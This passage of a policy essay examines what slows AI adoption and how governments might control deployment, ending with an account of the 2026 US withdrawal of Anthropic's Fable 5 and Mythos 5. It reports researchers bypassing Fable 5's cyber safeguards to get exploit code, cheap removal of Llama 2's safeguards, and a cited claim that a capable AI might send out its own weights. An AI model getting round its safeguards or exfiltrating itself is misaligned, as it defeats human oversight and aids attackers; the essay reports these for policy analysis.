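Narayanan and Kapoor think the market can reward patience, despite the pressure on firms to cut checking. Among self-driving companies, Waymo expanded cautiously, had the best safety record and came out ahead of its competitors. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber, which was notoriously lax about safety, had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety helped cause these results. But with so few companies, it's hard to rule out that Waymo just had better technology, and Cruise's fate also depended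 on a regulator who could revoke its licence.

**Liability** can delay the use of AI even after AI has become safer than people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that human errors cost a hospital $4 per scan on average and AI errors would cost $3. An insurer with no record of AI claims might charge $10 per scan to cover its uncertainty. AI would then cost the hospital more overall unless it saved at least $6 per scan in wages. After a few years of claims, the insurer might charge $4, which would remove the obstacle. Liability could even push hospitals to adopt AI if courts began to blame them for not using it.

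**Professional licensing** requirements don't loosen just because AI improves. Where the law says a licensed doctor must sign a prescription, an unlicensed system can't sign it, just as a skilled foreign-trained doctor without a local license can't. But AI can prepare the prescription for a doctor to sign, and patients can ask a chatbot for advice without seeing a doctor. Licensing limits what AI can authorize much more than how widely people use it. Legislators can also change the rules or add new ones, but limits they deliberately place on AI are a separate matter from existing rules that happen to block it.

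**Physical work** would probably take longest, because someone has to build the machines. If manufacturers made 1 million capable robots in the first year and doubled production every year, the total wouldn't pass 100 million until the seventh year. Even the AI Futures Project accepts that there are more barriers in industry, though it expects AI to help overcome them. Jobs that sound like a single task may also involve many. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, who inspect and repair the truck, secure the freight, deal with customers and often load and unload. Automating motorway driving wouldn't eliminate most of these duties.

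**Customers' preference for people** can persist however good AI becomes, because some customers care who does the work. It is uncertain how many would pay for a human professional once human-level AI exists, because nobody can observe that choice yet. Customers who avoid AI today may do so only because its work is worse.

**Resistance by workers** might grow as AI improves, since workers would have more to lose. A civil service union or a medical association can delay a change for years, but freelancers can do little when clients stop sending them work.

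Established firms face more of these frictions than new ones. A company that starts with AI has no old software to replace and no claims department to dismiss, so an insurer with 100 reluctant claims handlers could lose its customers to a new one with five. But a new company still has to comply with licensing laws, and it can't prove in a month that its product is safe over five years. The table gives a rough judgement of where a new company has the advantage and whether each friction mainly limits AI's reach, the volume of its work or its authority.

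| Friction | Can a new company avoid it? | What it mainly limits |
|---|---|---|
| Integration with existing systems | Mostly | Volume |
| Local knowledge | Partly | Volume |
| Proof of reliability | No | Authority |
| Liability | No | Authority |
| Professional licensing | No | Authority |
| Physical work | No | Volume |
| Customers' preference for people | Partly, by serving other customers | Reach |
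| Resistance by workers | Mostly | Volume |

The frictions that a new company can't avoid mostly limit AI's authority to make decisions. Human-level AI could therefore do a great deal of work fairly soon while licensed and insured people kept making the final decisions, at least on paper. Narayanan and Kapoor predict something close to this, with more and more human work consisting of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They would rather have audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs, with a person stepping in when something looks wrong, than have people approve every action. They think that requiring approval each time would either lead people to approve actions without checking them or make the firm uncompetitive.

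### Why so many people can use AI with so little effect

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If 40% of workers were users, they would average between half an hour and three and a half hours of use in a 40-hour week.

The study estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of work hours spent using it. That means an hour with AI produced about 25% more than an hour without it, but people used AI for too few hours to make much difference to the economy. These figures are more than two years old, so they are more useful for showing how wide use can coexist with small effects than for measuring AI's effect today.

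The same study reported that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20% of adults within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a PC was expensive, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free, and that the comparison leaves out how much people used each. In the later guide, they sum up their objection as "deployment is not diffusion", using "deployment" to mean only making a product available, not putting it to work. ChatGPT reached about 100 million users in two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later, so the early figure mostly measured how many people were curious.

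Narayanan and Kapoor also note that less than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, on a given day nearly a year after their release. Use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably take this as a sign that developers have to build better products. But the example fits poorly with the view that human habits will slow AI down for decades, because OpenAI removed the choice and users didn't have to learn anything.

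The AI Futures Project collected figures that make adoption look much faster. In one study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a Stack Overflow survey, 62% of programmers said they used AI to help write code, and in another, 51% of government employees used it daily or several times a week. These figures are second-hand and, like most surveys of use, mostly measure how many people use AI, not how much work it does.

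The amount AI produces doesn't show how much a company gains from it. Cursor, an AI code editor, claimed a million daily users and almost a billion lines of code a day, or nearly a thousand lines per user. Before that code can earn a company more, someone has to review it, combine it with the rest of the product and release it, and customers have to want the result.

The slowest step often determines how long the whole process takes. If AI makes a share s of the process f times faster, the new time is

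T × (1 − s + s/f)

where T is the original time. Suppose a building permit takes ten weeks. The architect needs one week to prepare the application, the official needs four to assess it, and the public has five weeks to comment. If AI makes the architect ten times faster, the permit takes 9.1 weeks. The architect may honestly report an enormous gain, while the client hardly notices. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide says that AI often ends up speeding up steps like this one, because earlier technologies have already removed the easy delays and regulation protects many of the others.

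Human-level AI could also do the official's assessment. If that became ten times faster too, the permit would take 5.5 weeks. Almost all of that would be the public's five weeks, which only a change in the rules could shorten.

Some uses of AI don't add to output even when they work perfectly. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many motions, they do twice the work to settle the same dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor see this kind of arms race in legal services and in scientific research. More capable AI could make it worse, so wide deployment would not guarantee much growth.

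AI can also lower the price of work so much that AI's contribution looks small. If the price of a translation falls from $100 to $1 and customers buy 20 times as many, their spending falls by 80%. Statisticians try to correct official figures for falling prices, but they may miss part of the benefit when people translate things that nobody would have paid to translate before.

The AI Futures Project objects to measuring AI's importance by hours of use. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it changed retail, and a government official could settle an important policy in one session with a chatbot. The group suggests looking instead at what users are willing to pay, which has grown very quickly. Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion supports this, but it is still less than a tenth of one per cent of world output, which is more than $100 trillion a year.

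### What today's figures can't settle

Low use today may reflect missing capability rather than slow adoption. The best agents fail about four in five of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so a firm that keeps hiring freelancers for such projects may do so because agents can't yet do the work. We can't infer from its choice what it would do with an agent that succeeded as often as the freelancers.

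A fairer test is how long employers took to switch to AI for work where it already comes close to matching people. Narayanan and Kapoor mention copywriters and translators as exceptions to their general finding that AI helps professionals more than it replaces them. Both groups had lost a substantial number of jobs by the time the essay appeared, less than two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. That is much closer to the time it takes to hire someone new than to the time electrification took.

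Employers' quick switch to AI for copywriting and translation is weak evidence about how quickly hospitals or construction sites would adopt it. Copywriters and translators often work remotely, mostly don't need a licence, and produce text that a client can use without changing anything else. Employers may have switched quickly because hardly any of the remaining obstacles applied to this work.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and militaries, so slow adoption elsewhere would change little. Of the three, governments seem the least likely to adopt AI quickly, since many are slow to replace even their computers. Militaries have a strong reason to hurry, and the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

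AI companies have the fewest reasons to wait. Much of their work is software and research, their staff are unusually good at using AI, and few laws limit what they do internally. A developer can give a new model to its own engineers months before a hospital has finished negotiating a contract to use it.

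## Ways of controlling deployment and what makes them hold

A hospital's slow contract negotiations delay AI deployment unintentionally. Governments can also restrict it deliberately by making AI more expensive to use, limiting who may use it and for what, stopping a developer from selling a model, rationing compute, or forbidding anyone to build the system. Each of these measures changes a different part of the decision to deploy AI without changing the rest.

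### Taxing AI work

Suppose an hour of AI work costs $20, including the checking, and an hour of equally good human work costs $50. With a tax of $25 an hour, AI costs $45 and is still cheaper. Only a tax above $30 stops employers from replacing people with AI. If the cost of AI then falls to $5, the tax has to exceed $45. If the government had left it at $31, AI would be $14 an hour cheaper than a person, even though nobody had repealed or evaded the tax.

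A small tax on AI can raise money but will save hardly any jobs. Dario Amodei suggested to Axios in May 2025 that perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue could go to the government, which would be 60 cents on $20 of AI work.

The automation tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose charges each firm for the sales its layoffs cost its rivals, which came to $27 per task in the ten-firm example. If cheaper AI raises the saving per task from $60 to $80, the right tax is still $27. Firms then automate 50% of their tasks instead of 30%, which is now the best rate for them jointly. Keeping them at 30% would require a $47 tax. So a tax that corrects for lost demand lets AI spread as it improves, while one meant to hold use down has to rise whenever AI gets cheaper.

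Either tax has to be based on something the government can measure. A firm that starts out with AI has never laid anyone off, so its tax return won't show any automated jobs. The government could tax tokens instead, but then a nurse who asks a chatbot about a drug would pay at the same rate as an insurer that has replaced its clerks.

### The growing reward for breaking a rule

Under a prohibitive tax on AI, an honest firm pays a person $50 an hour. A firm that secretly uses untaxed AI saves $30 an hour when AI costs $20, and $45 when it costs $5. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine needed to deter cheating has to exceed $300 per hour of illegal use when AI costs $20, and $450 once it costs $5.

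The pressure for repeal can grow even faster, because better AI can do more kinds of work. Suppose people paid $50 an hour do a billion hours of work a year that AI could do for $20 an hour. Employers would save $30 billion a year if the government dropped the tax. If AI improves until it can do two billion hours at $5, they would save $90 billion. A licence or a compute cap blocks the same savings, so any fixed control comes under more pressure as AI improves.

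### Liability

Liability raises the expected cost of using or supplying AI by making someone pay for the harm it causes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product. Someone injured by a defective AI system can therefore claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes tougher rules for the most dangerous AI systems, those that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Their developers would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they weren't at fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any responsible company and leave the companies to divide the bill. Executives could face criminal charges in some cases. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems would face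 only the ordinary rules, as would those who could prove that a powerful system was under control.

Legal liability gives a developer a reason to leave decisions with people, but it has two gaps. A company that can pay at most $100 billion won't be deterred by the other $900 billion of damage from a $1 trillion accident. And if an AI system does accounts flawlessly and puts every accountant in town out of work, nobody has grounds to sue.

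### Licences and release approval

A licence limits who may use AI or for which tasks. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy, while letting licensed therapists use it for administrative and supporting work. Restrepo's tireless AI therapist would be illegal there no matter how good it was. But someone in Chicago can still talk through a divorce with a general chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy.

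Release approval restricts what suppliers can offer. Since 2023, China has required developers to pass a security assessment and register before they offer generative AI to the public if it could influence public opinion. The rules don't cover organisations that build such systems only for internal use.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to tell the provider of a released general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion. A model that earned $2 billion a month would cover that in five weeks, so losing European customers would probably worry the company more than the fine.

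Aguirre considers the EU's AI Act too weak to stop AGI. It exempts military AI, is hard to enforce against American firms, and at most keeps a dangerous system out of Europe without preventing anyone from building it. He would instead impose licensing requirements that get stricter as systems become more capable. Developers of modest systems would only have to notify the regulator, while developers of the most capable systems would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety and controllability before starting development.

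Even a strict safety test may do little to reduce ordinary use, since an approved model can still replace a claims department. Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* points out that safeguards can stop a model from helping to build a bomb but do nothing about the disruption of labour, which comes from permitted uses. The US restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026 also applied to particular models and didn't ration AI work in general.

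### Compute caps and development bans

A compute cap limits how much processing AI systems can do. Aguirre would start with limits of 10²⁷ operations on the total compute behind any model's output and 10²⁰ operations per second on its running speed. By his rough conversion, that speed would require about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If a digital worker needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, as in the brain-based estimate above, one system at the speed limit could do the work of 100,000 people.

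But the limit applies to each system separately, so a country could run many of them. To limit the total volume of AI work, a government would have to ration all the compute in use. Aguirre's cap is instead meant to prevent superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

Better algorithms would also make the cap less effective. Aguirre cites a study that found the compute needed to reach a given level of image recognition performance fell 2.5-fold a year. If that held for the most capable systems, a cap of 10²⁷ operations would have to fall to about 6 × 10²⁵ within three years to keep capability from rising. He accepts that a compute limit wouldn't be useful for very long in that case.

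A development ban prevents the capability from being built, so it also prevents internal use. Aguirre wants governments to prohibit superintelligence outright. His liability rules and licences would amount to a conditional ban on full AGI, because companies would have to hold off until they could show that the system was controllable. He also endorses a stricter plan, *A Narrow Path*, which would put all frontier development under a single international body, but he thinks it needs even more political will than his own.

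In the meantime, Aguirre would allow "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it doesn't combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Human-level AI has to be fairly general and competent to do most paid work, so complying would mainly mean limiting its autonomy. An insurer could then let AI draft every decision on a claim if a person approved each one. AI might still be used almost as widely and as much as it would be without the limit. The approvals might also be a weak check, since Aguirre himself expects that people who supervise very capable AI could end up just clicking "yes, go ahead". A regulator would have to decide when such a system no longer counted as Tool AI.

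### What enforcement takes

A control is easier to enforce if there are few suppliers and they depend on something inspectors can see. AI chips fit these conditions best. According to Aguirre, one firm (ASML) makes the machines that etch them, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips, and a few companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google turn them into finished hardware. A government that wants to cap compute can therefore start with a handful of companies instead of searching every office for forbidden software.

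The chips could also help with verification. Each one can hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign messages. To check where a chip is, a monitoring station sends it a message and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. The owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer.

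A chip could also run only a licensed amount of computation before it needed new permission, which would let a regulator switch off a model by withholding it. Another feature could restrict which other chips a chip connects to, and so limit the size of a cluster. Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of these controls.

Chip monitoring is better at measuring how much computation someone does than at identifying what it is for. A chip processing a million insurance claims looks much like one helping with a million homework questions. Korzekwa (2023) makes a similar point about training in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*. Neighbours soon notice when someone starts building a nuclear power station, but a data centre that trains an AI model can be hard to tell apart from one that updates a search engine. Chip monitoring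 therefore suits a compute cap much better than a ban on AI therapy, which inspectors would have to enforce by checking on clinics.

Rival states also have to agree. Aguirre thinks the United States and China must each decide for its own reasons not to build superintelligence, and then use verification to reassure each other. As with military AI, verification helps only if each would hold back once it was sure the other was doing the same. An agreement to limit ordinary office AI seems harder to reach than one on superintelligence, because neither government has much to fear from the other's companies using AI for work such as insurance.

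### How controls leak

Open models give users a way around rules on closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open models lagged closed ones by around three months on average. By 2026 the estimate had risen to four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity, though estimates vary with the model and the test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compared two Chinese open models with earlier closed ones. One of them, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months before it on 70 narrow tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before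 it. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

These figures suggest that a rule binding only closed developers would delay access for most users by a few months. But the figures apply when closed developers keep advancing. If a rule stopped that progress, open developers might catch up in four months and then overtake them. Or open developers might slow down, because they would have less to copy.

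Developers can copy a model by training another one on its answers, which is called distillation. The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3, another Chinese model, trails the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, even though it beats GLM-5.2. That would make sense if closed models refuse the hardest cyber requests, leaving few answers to copy. Approving a model for sale gives rivals a chance to copy it this way, so keeping it off the market prevents almost all such copying.

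Thieves could also steal the weights, or an employee could leak them. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) adds that a sufficiently capable system might send out its own weights. The article argues that safeguards would soon be useless in any of these cases, and notes that removing them from Meta's open Llama 2 model cost about $200 in server fees.

Anyone who obtains a model's weights still needs chips to run them. If a developer has a million chips and a thief has a thousand, the thief can do about a thousandth of the work. Compute controls could therefore limit the volume of AI work even after a model leaks. This protection weakens over time because models that fit on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year, as Epoch AI found in August 2025.

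Foreign suppliers are harder to exclude. The leading open models in these comparisons are Chinese, so an American rule wouldn't bind their makers. A firm could also have its accounts prepared in a country that allows AI, and customs officers couldn't tell whether a person or a machine had done the work.

How much a leak matters depends on what the control is for. One criminal with an unrestricted copy may be enough to defeat a rule against cyberattacks. But a bank isn't likely to run its mortgage business on a stolen model, because its auditors, insurers and staff would notice, and it has a lot to lose. A rule that large employers obey could greatly reduce how much work AI does, even if anyone could download an equally good model.

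### Technologies that countries held back

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. Korzekwa summarises the group's first three case studies, which Jeffrey Heninger researched.

Many countries have limited **nuclear power**. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 after a referendum and has not run one since. According to Korzekwa, safety rules in the United States raised the cost of building a plant tenfold. Plants got cheaper as more were built until about 1970. Then costs rose, partly because builders completed fewer plants and so had fewer chances to learn. Restricting deployment therefore slowed development too. That might not happen with AI, because a developer can keep improving a model by using it internally.

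Ethics boards have for decades allowed few human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or drug. Korzekwa estimates that such trials could have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, yet the first one for covid began only after regulators had approved several vaccines. A drug company that ran such a trial without permission would lose its standing in medicine and perhaps go out of business, but using AI to process invoices carries no such stigma.

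Cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, a form of geoengineering, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion, but nobody has done it at scale. Climate scientists and campaigners discouraged even research until 2006, when the prominent scientist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. The number of papers rose more than 20-fold within two years. Critics object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, which is partly because they have opposed experiments. A taboo of this kind works best on a small field at an early stage, whereas AI research is already huge.

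**Human germline editing**, which changes genes that children inherit, is illegal in many countries. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention has prohibited it since 1999 in the states that ratified it. The bans have mostly held, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Any competitive advantage from edited children would take decades to appear, whereas an employer can save money by using AI within a week.

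The EU has restricted growing **genetically modified crops** more than consuming them. It approved no new modified crops from 1998 to 2004, and its farmers still grow only one, a type of maize, mainly in Spain and Portugal. American farmers plant modified varieties on more than 90% of their maize and soybean land. But European livestock eat large amounts of imported modified soya. A region can evidently give up a profitable technology for over a quarter of a century while still buying what others make with it. Nearly every industry could use AI, though, so a country that gave it up would lose far more than one that gave up modified crops.

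Korzekwa's main doubt about his three cases is whether anyone was strongly tempted. Getting a vaccine a month earlier can be worth a great deal to the public but earn the company that sells it very little extra. AI suppliers can charge for most of the work their systems do, and employers keep the savings, so both have more reason to resist a ban.

### Is restraint only a delay?

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) reject the idea that societies choose their technologies. They argue that countries could give up nuclear power because coal and gas could supply electricity nearly as cheaply. In their view, efforts to stop a technology fail when it offers a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. US restrictions on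 strong encryption collapsed within about five years in the 1990s. All three writers work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, and their essay ends with a recruitment notice.

The people who do the work now are a substitute for human-level AI, but a close one only while their cost is similar. If AI cost $45 an hour and a person cost $50, a country could give up AI as easily as Italy gave up nuclear reactors, but it would be much harder if AI cost $5 an hour.

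In *Technocalvinism*, Drago objects that Mechanize's theory is unfalsifiable, because Mechanize can call a technology decisive if it spreads and not decisive enough if it doesn't. Drago, who co-founded Workshop Labs, a rival sort of AI company, adds that governments and investors changed which technology won by backing renewable energy long before it could compete. His first objection is good if we can only judge decisiveness afterwards. But someone could define the advantage in advance, for instance as the share of costs saved in the first year, and human-level AI would score highly on most such measures.

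*Paths Untaken*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (Verfassungsblog, 2022), gives a more hopeful reading of history, listing dozens of abandoned technologies, from radiological weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft. People remember failed arms control better than weapons that nobody built, so they probably underestimate how often restraint works. States gave up most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. This counts against Mechanize's claim, since Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as the true test.

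But many of the projects in Maas's list ended because of cost, infighting or doubts about whether they would work. He also finds that AI lacks several features that helped restraint in the past. The restrained technologies often took many years to build and earned nothing along the way, a single institution often controlled them, or the public disliked them. AI developers earn money from each intermediate model. Each country that gives up nuclear weapons also makes the world somewhat safer, but a few remaining suppliers could serve the whole world with AI.

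Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology. This concession matters because a twenty-year delay, though a failure by their standard, would last for the rest of a 45-year-old accountant's career.

### The case against strong control

The most obvious loss from restricting AI is the work it would have done. Suppose AI can do a job for $20 an hour, and the person it replaces moves to other work worth $35. The country is then $15 an hour better off with AI, and a prohibitive tax would forfeit that gain. If the person finds nothing else to do, the country spends $20 on something a willing worker could have done. As AI gets cheaper, even modest new jobs make the restriction wasteful. Barnett and colleagues expect much larger losses, because they think automated research would produce cures that dramatically extend billions of lives.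 That is speculative, but caution can also cause deaths. Korzekwa attributes thousands a year to restrictions on nuclear power in some countries.

Regulators may not weigh such losses properly. Korzekwa notes that the public blames them when something they approved goes wrong, but gives them little credit when it goes well and seldom blames them for blocking something good. Regulators may also demand evidence that nobody can collect without their permission, as happened with geoengineering. A hospital that needs 30,000 cases to prove an AI system reliable can't collect them if the regulator requires that proof before it allows the system to be used.

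Controls can also protect incumbents. An association of accountants has a reason to support a law requiring an accountant to sign off tax returns prepared by AI, whether or not this prevents mistakes. Anthropic could easily afford a $20 million safety assessment that would be impossible for a start-up with $5 million. Aguirre observes that most large AI companies nevertheless opposed SB 1047, a fairly mild Californian safety bill. That suggests they don't generally expect regulation to benefit them, though a company may dislike a rule and still gain from its effect on smaller rivals.

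Whoever controls access to AI can abuse that control. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so a security review can also enforce political conformity. A government that licensed every hour of AI computation could cut off a newspaper or an opposition party, or reserve the best systems for itself, which would concentrate power even if AI use stayed low. Aguirre admits that, within a country, his scheme would look much like nationalising computation.

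He suggests that chips could require signed permission from several authorities. If three of five authorities had to sign, one corrupt authority would need two allies to grant access or withhold it. That gives some protection if the five are rival governments, but very little if the same president appoints them all.

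## The US restrictions on frontier models in 2026

In June 2026, a letter from a single US official forced a company to withdraw two of the world's most capable AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, and that night the company disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for developers and the government to prepare the release of such models.

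### The voluntary framework

The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about models that are unusually good at cybersecurity work, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Government agencies were to develop classified tests of this ability. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

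A developer can choose to ask the government whether its model is covered. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to select those partners. The order gives no criteria for selecting them (A&O Shearman, *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*). The order also states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

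The administration had considered stricter versions. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14. Ninety days would use up most of a four-month lead. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that officials reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. Trump said he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of the US lead over China.

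### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the version for the general public, has safeguards that block a lot of cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. In the letter, which Bloomberg saw, he threatened civil and criminal penalties and set no end date. A law firm's overview on Mondaq (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

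Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to them. Its other models stayed available.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It therefore restricted some internal use.

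Lutnick based the restrictions on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about items that could reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the Commerce Department had never before treated remote access to a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that letting a foreigner use software over the internet isn't an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it didn't yet have that power.

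### How serious was the bypass?

The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 hindered attackers very little, because they could have used one of the other models.

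Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and Lutnick's letter contained no reasons that outsiders could compare it with. Mayer Brown also cites public reports that the bypass gave access to Fable's unrestricted ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks, whereas Anthropic says the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known. A bypass that exposes only minor flaws could still be a sign that a worse one exists. But Anthropic said that in thousands of hours of testing, testers hadn't found a universal jailbreak, which is a bypass that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

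The company didn't object to the government having the power to block releases. It wanted Congress to create a transparent process based on technical facts, and argued that withdrawing models over a bypass this narrow would stop almost every new release in the industry.

### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5* reports that the exemption covered foreign staff at Anthropic and at the approved organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a Semafor report that the trusted partners included more than 100 US institutions. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

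The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also stops harmless coding requests more often, and these then go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the restriction left programmers with a small but lasting inconvenience.

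The classifier may not have persuaded the government by itself. Bove (2026) reports in Fortune that Lutnick described the two weeks of talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for its tests.

Press accounts of these weeks disagree on several details. PC Watch's *Claude Mythos 5が米一部企業で利用可能に。Fable 5の一般再開はまだ* (2026) dates the release to 10 June and the order to 13 June because it uses Japanese time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* counts 19 days from the order to its end, but 12 to 30 June is 18 days. Tech Jack Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026) corrects the site's earlier report that Fable 5 had returned on 18 June. The overview on Mondaq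 says Anthropic released Mythos 5 in April, but that release was Mythos Preview.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. It had planned a wider launch but limited access at the government's request, and it told the government who the partners were. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI launched the models publicly 13 days later, on 9 July.

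OpenAI complied without an export order. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said the limited release was the best route to a broad release within weeks, but that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no problem with extensive safety tests, but wrote in a post quoted by TechCentral, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

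The delay covered all three GPT-5.6 models, although the government was concerned about security and the flagship, Sol, was the most capable at cyber work. OpenAI described the mid-range model, Terra, as about as good as GPT-5.5 at half the price. An insurer spending $10,000 a day on GPT-5.5 could have saved about $5,000 a day by switching to Terra, or about $65,000 over the 13-day delay. A security measure can therefore unintentionally slow the replacement of human work a little.

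### Who chose the customers?

Two unnamed people told CNBC that the White House had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models, in a story of 17 July available as ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). One of them said developers would need explicit government approval for their partners in future releases. The government had just launched Gold Eagle, a programme that works with private companies to find and fix software flaws, and a CNBC source said the programme would put the White House in charge of approving access.

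A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official said that all testing and meetings were voluntary and that companies alone decided when to release a model and how widely.

The denial doesn't fit the events of June, when Anthropic needed a licence for Mythos 5 and the Commerce Department exempted particular organisations. It is harder to judge for later releases, because the claim that approval had become a general rule rests on two anonymous sources, and the executive order provides only for voluntary cooperation in choosing early users. But after the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which partners could have Mythos 5, so officials evidently had some influence without a licence requirement.

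A request can be legally voluntary and still hard to refuse. Suppose a two-week limited release costs a developer $1 billion in sales, while an order like Lutnick's would cost it $4 billion. Agreeing is then cheaper if refusal carries more than a 25% chance of an order. After 12 June, developers had good reason to take that chance seriously. The White House official and CNBC's sources could therefore have been describing the same arrangement, with the official referring to its legal form and the sources to how it worked in practice.

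### From the framework to the September accord

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House withheld the document, the tests and the date when companies would start using them. It also wouldn't disclose who had seen the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) notes that the White House still hadn't published the text by 10 September.

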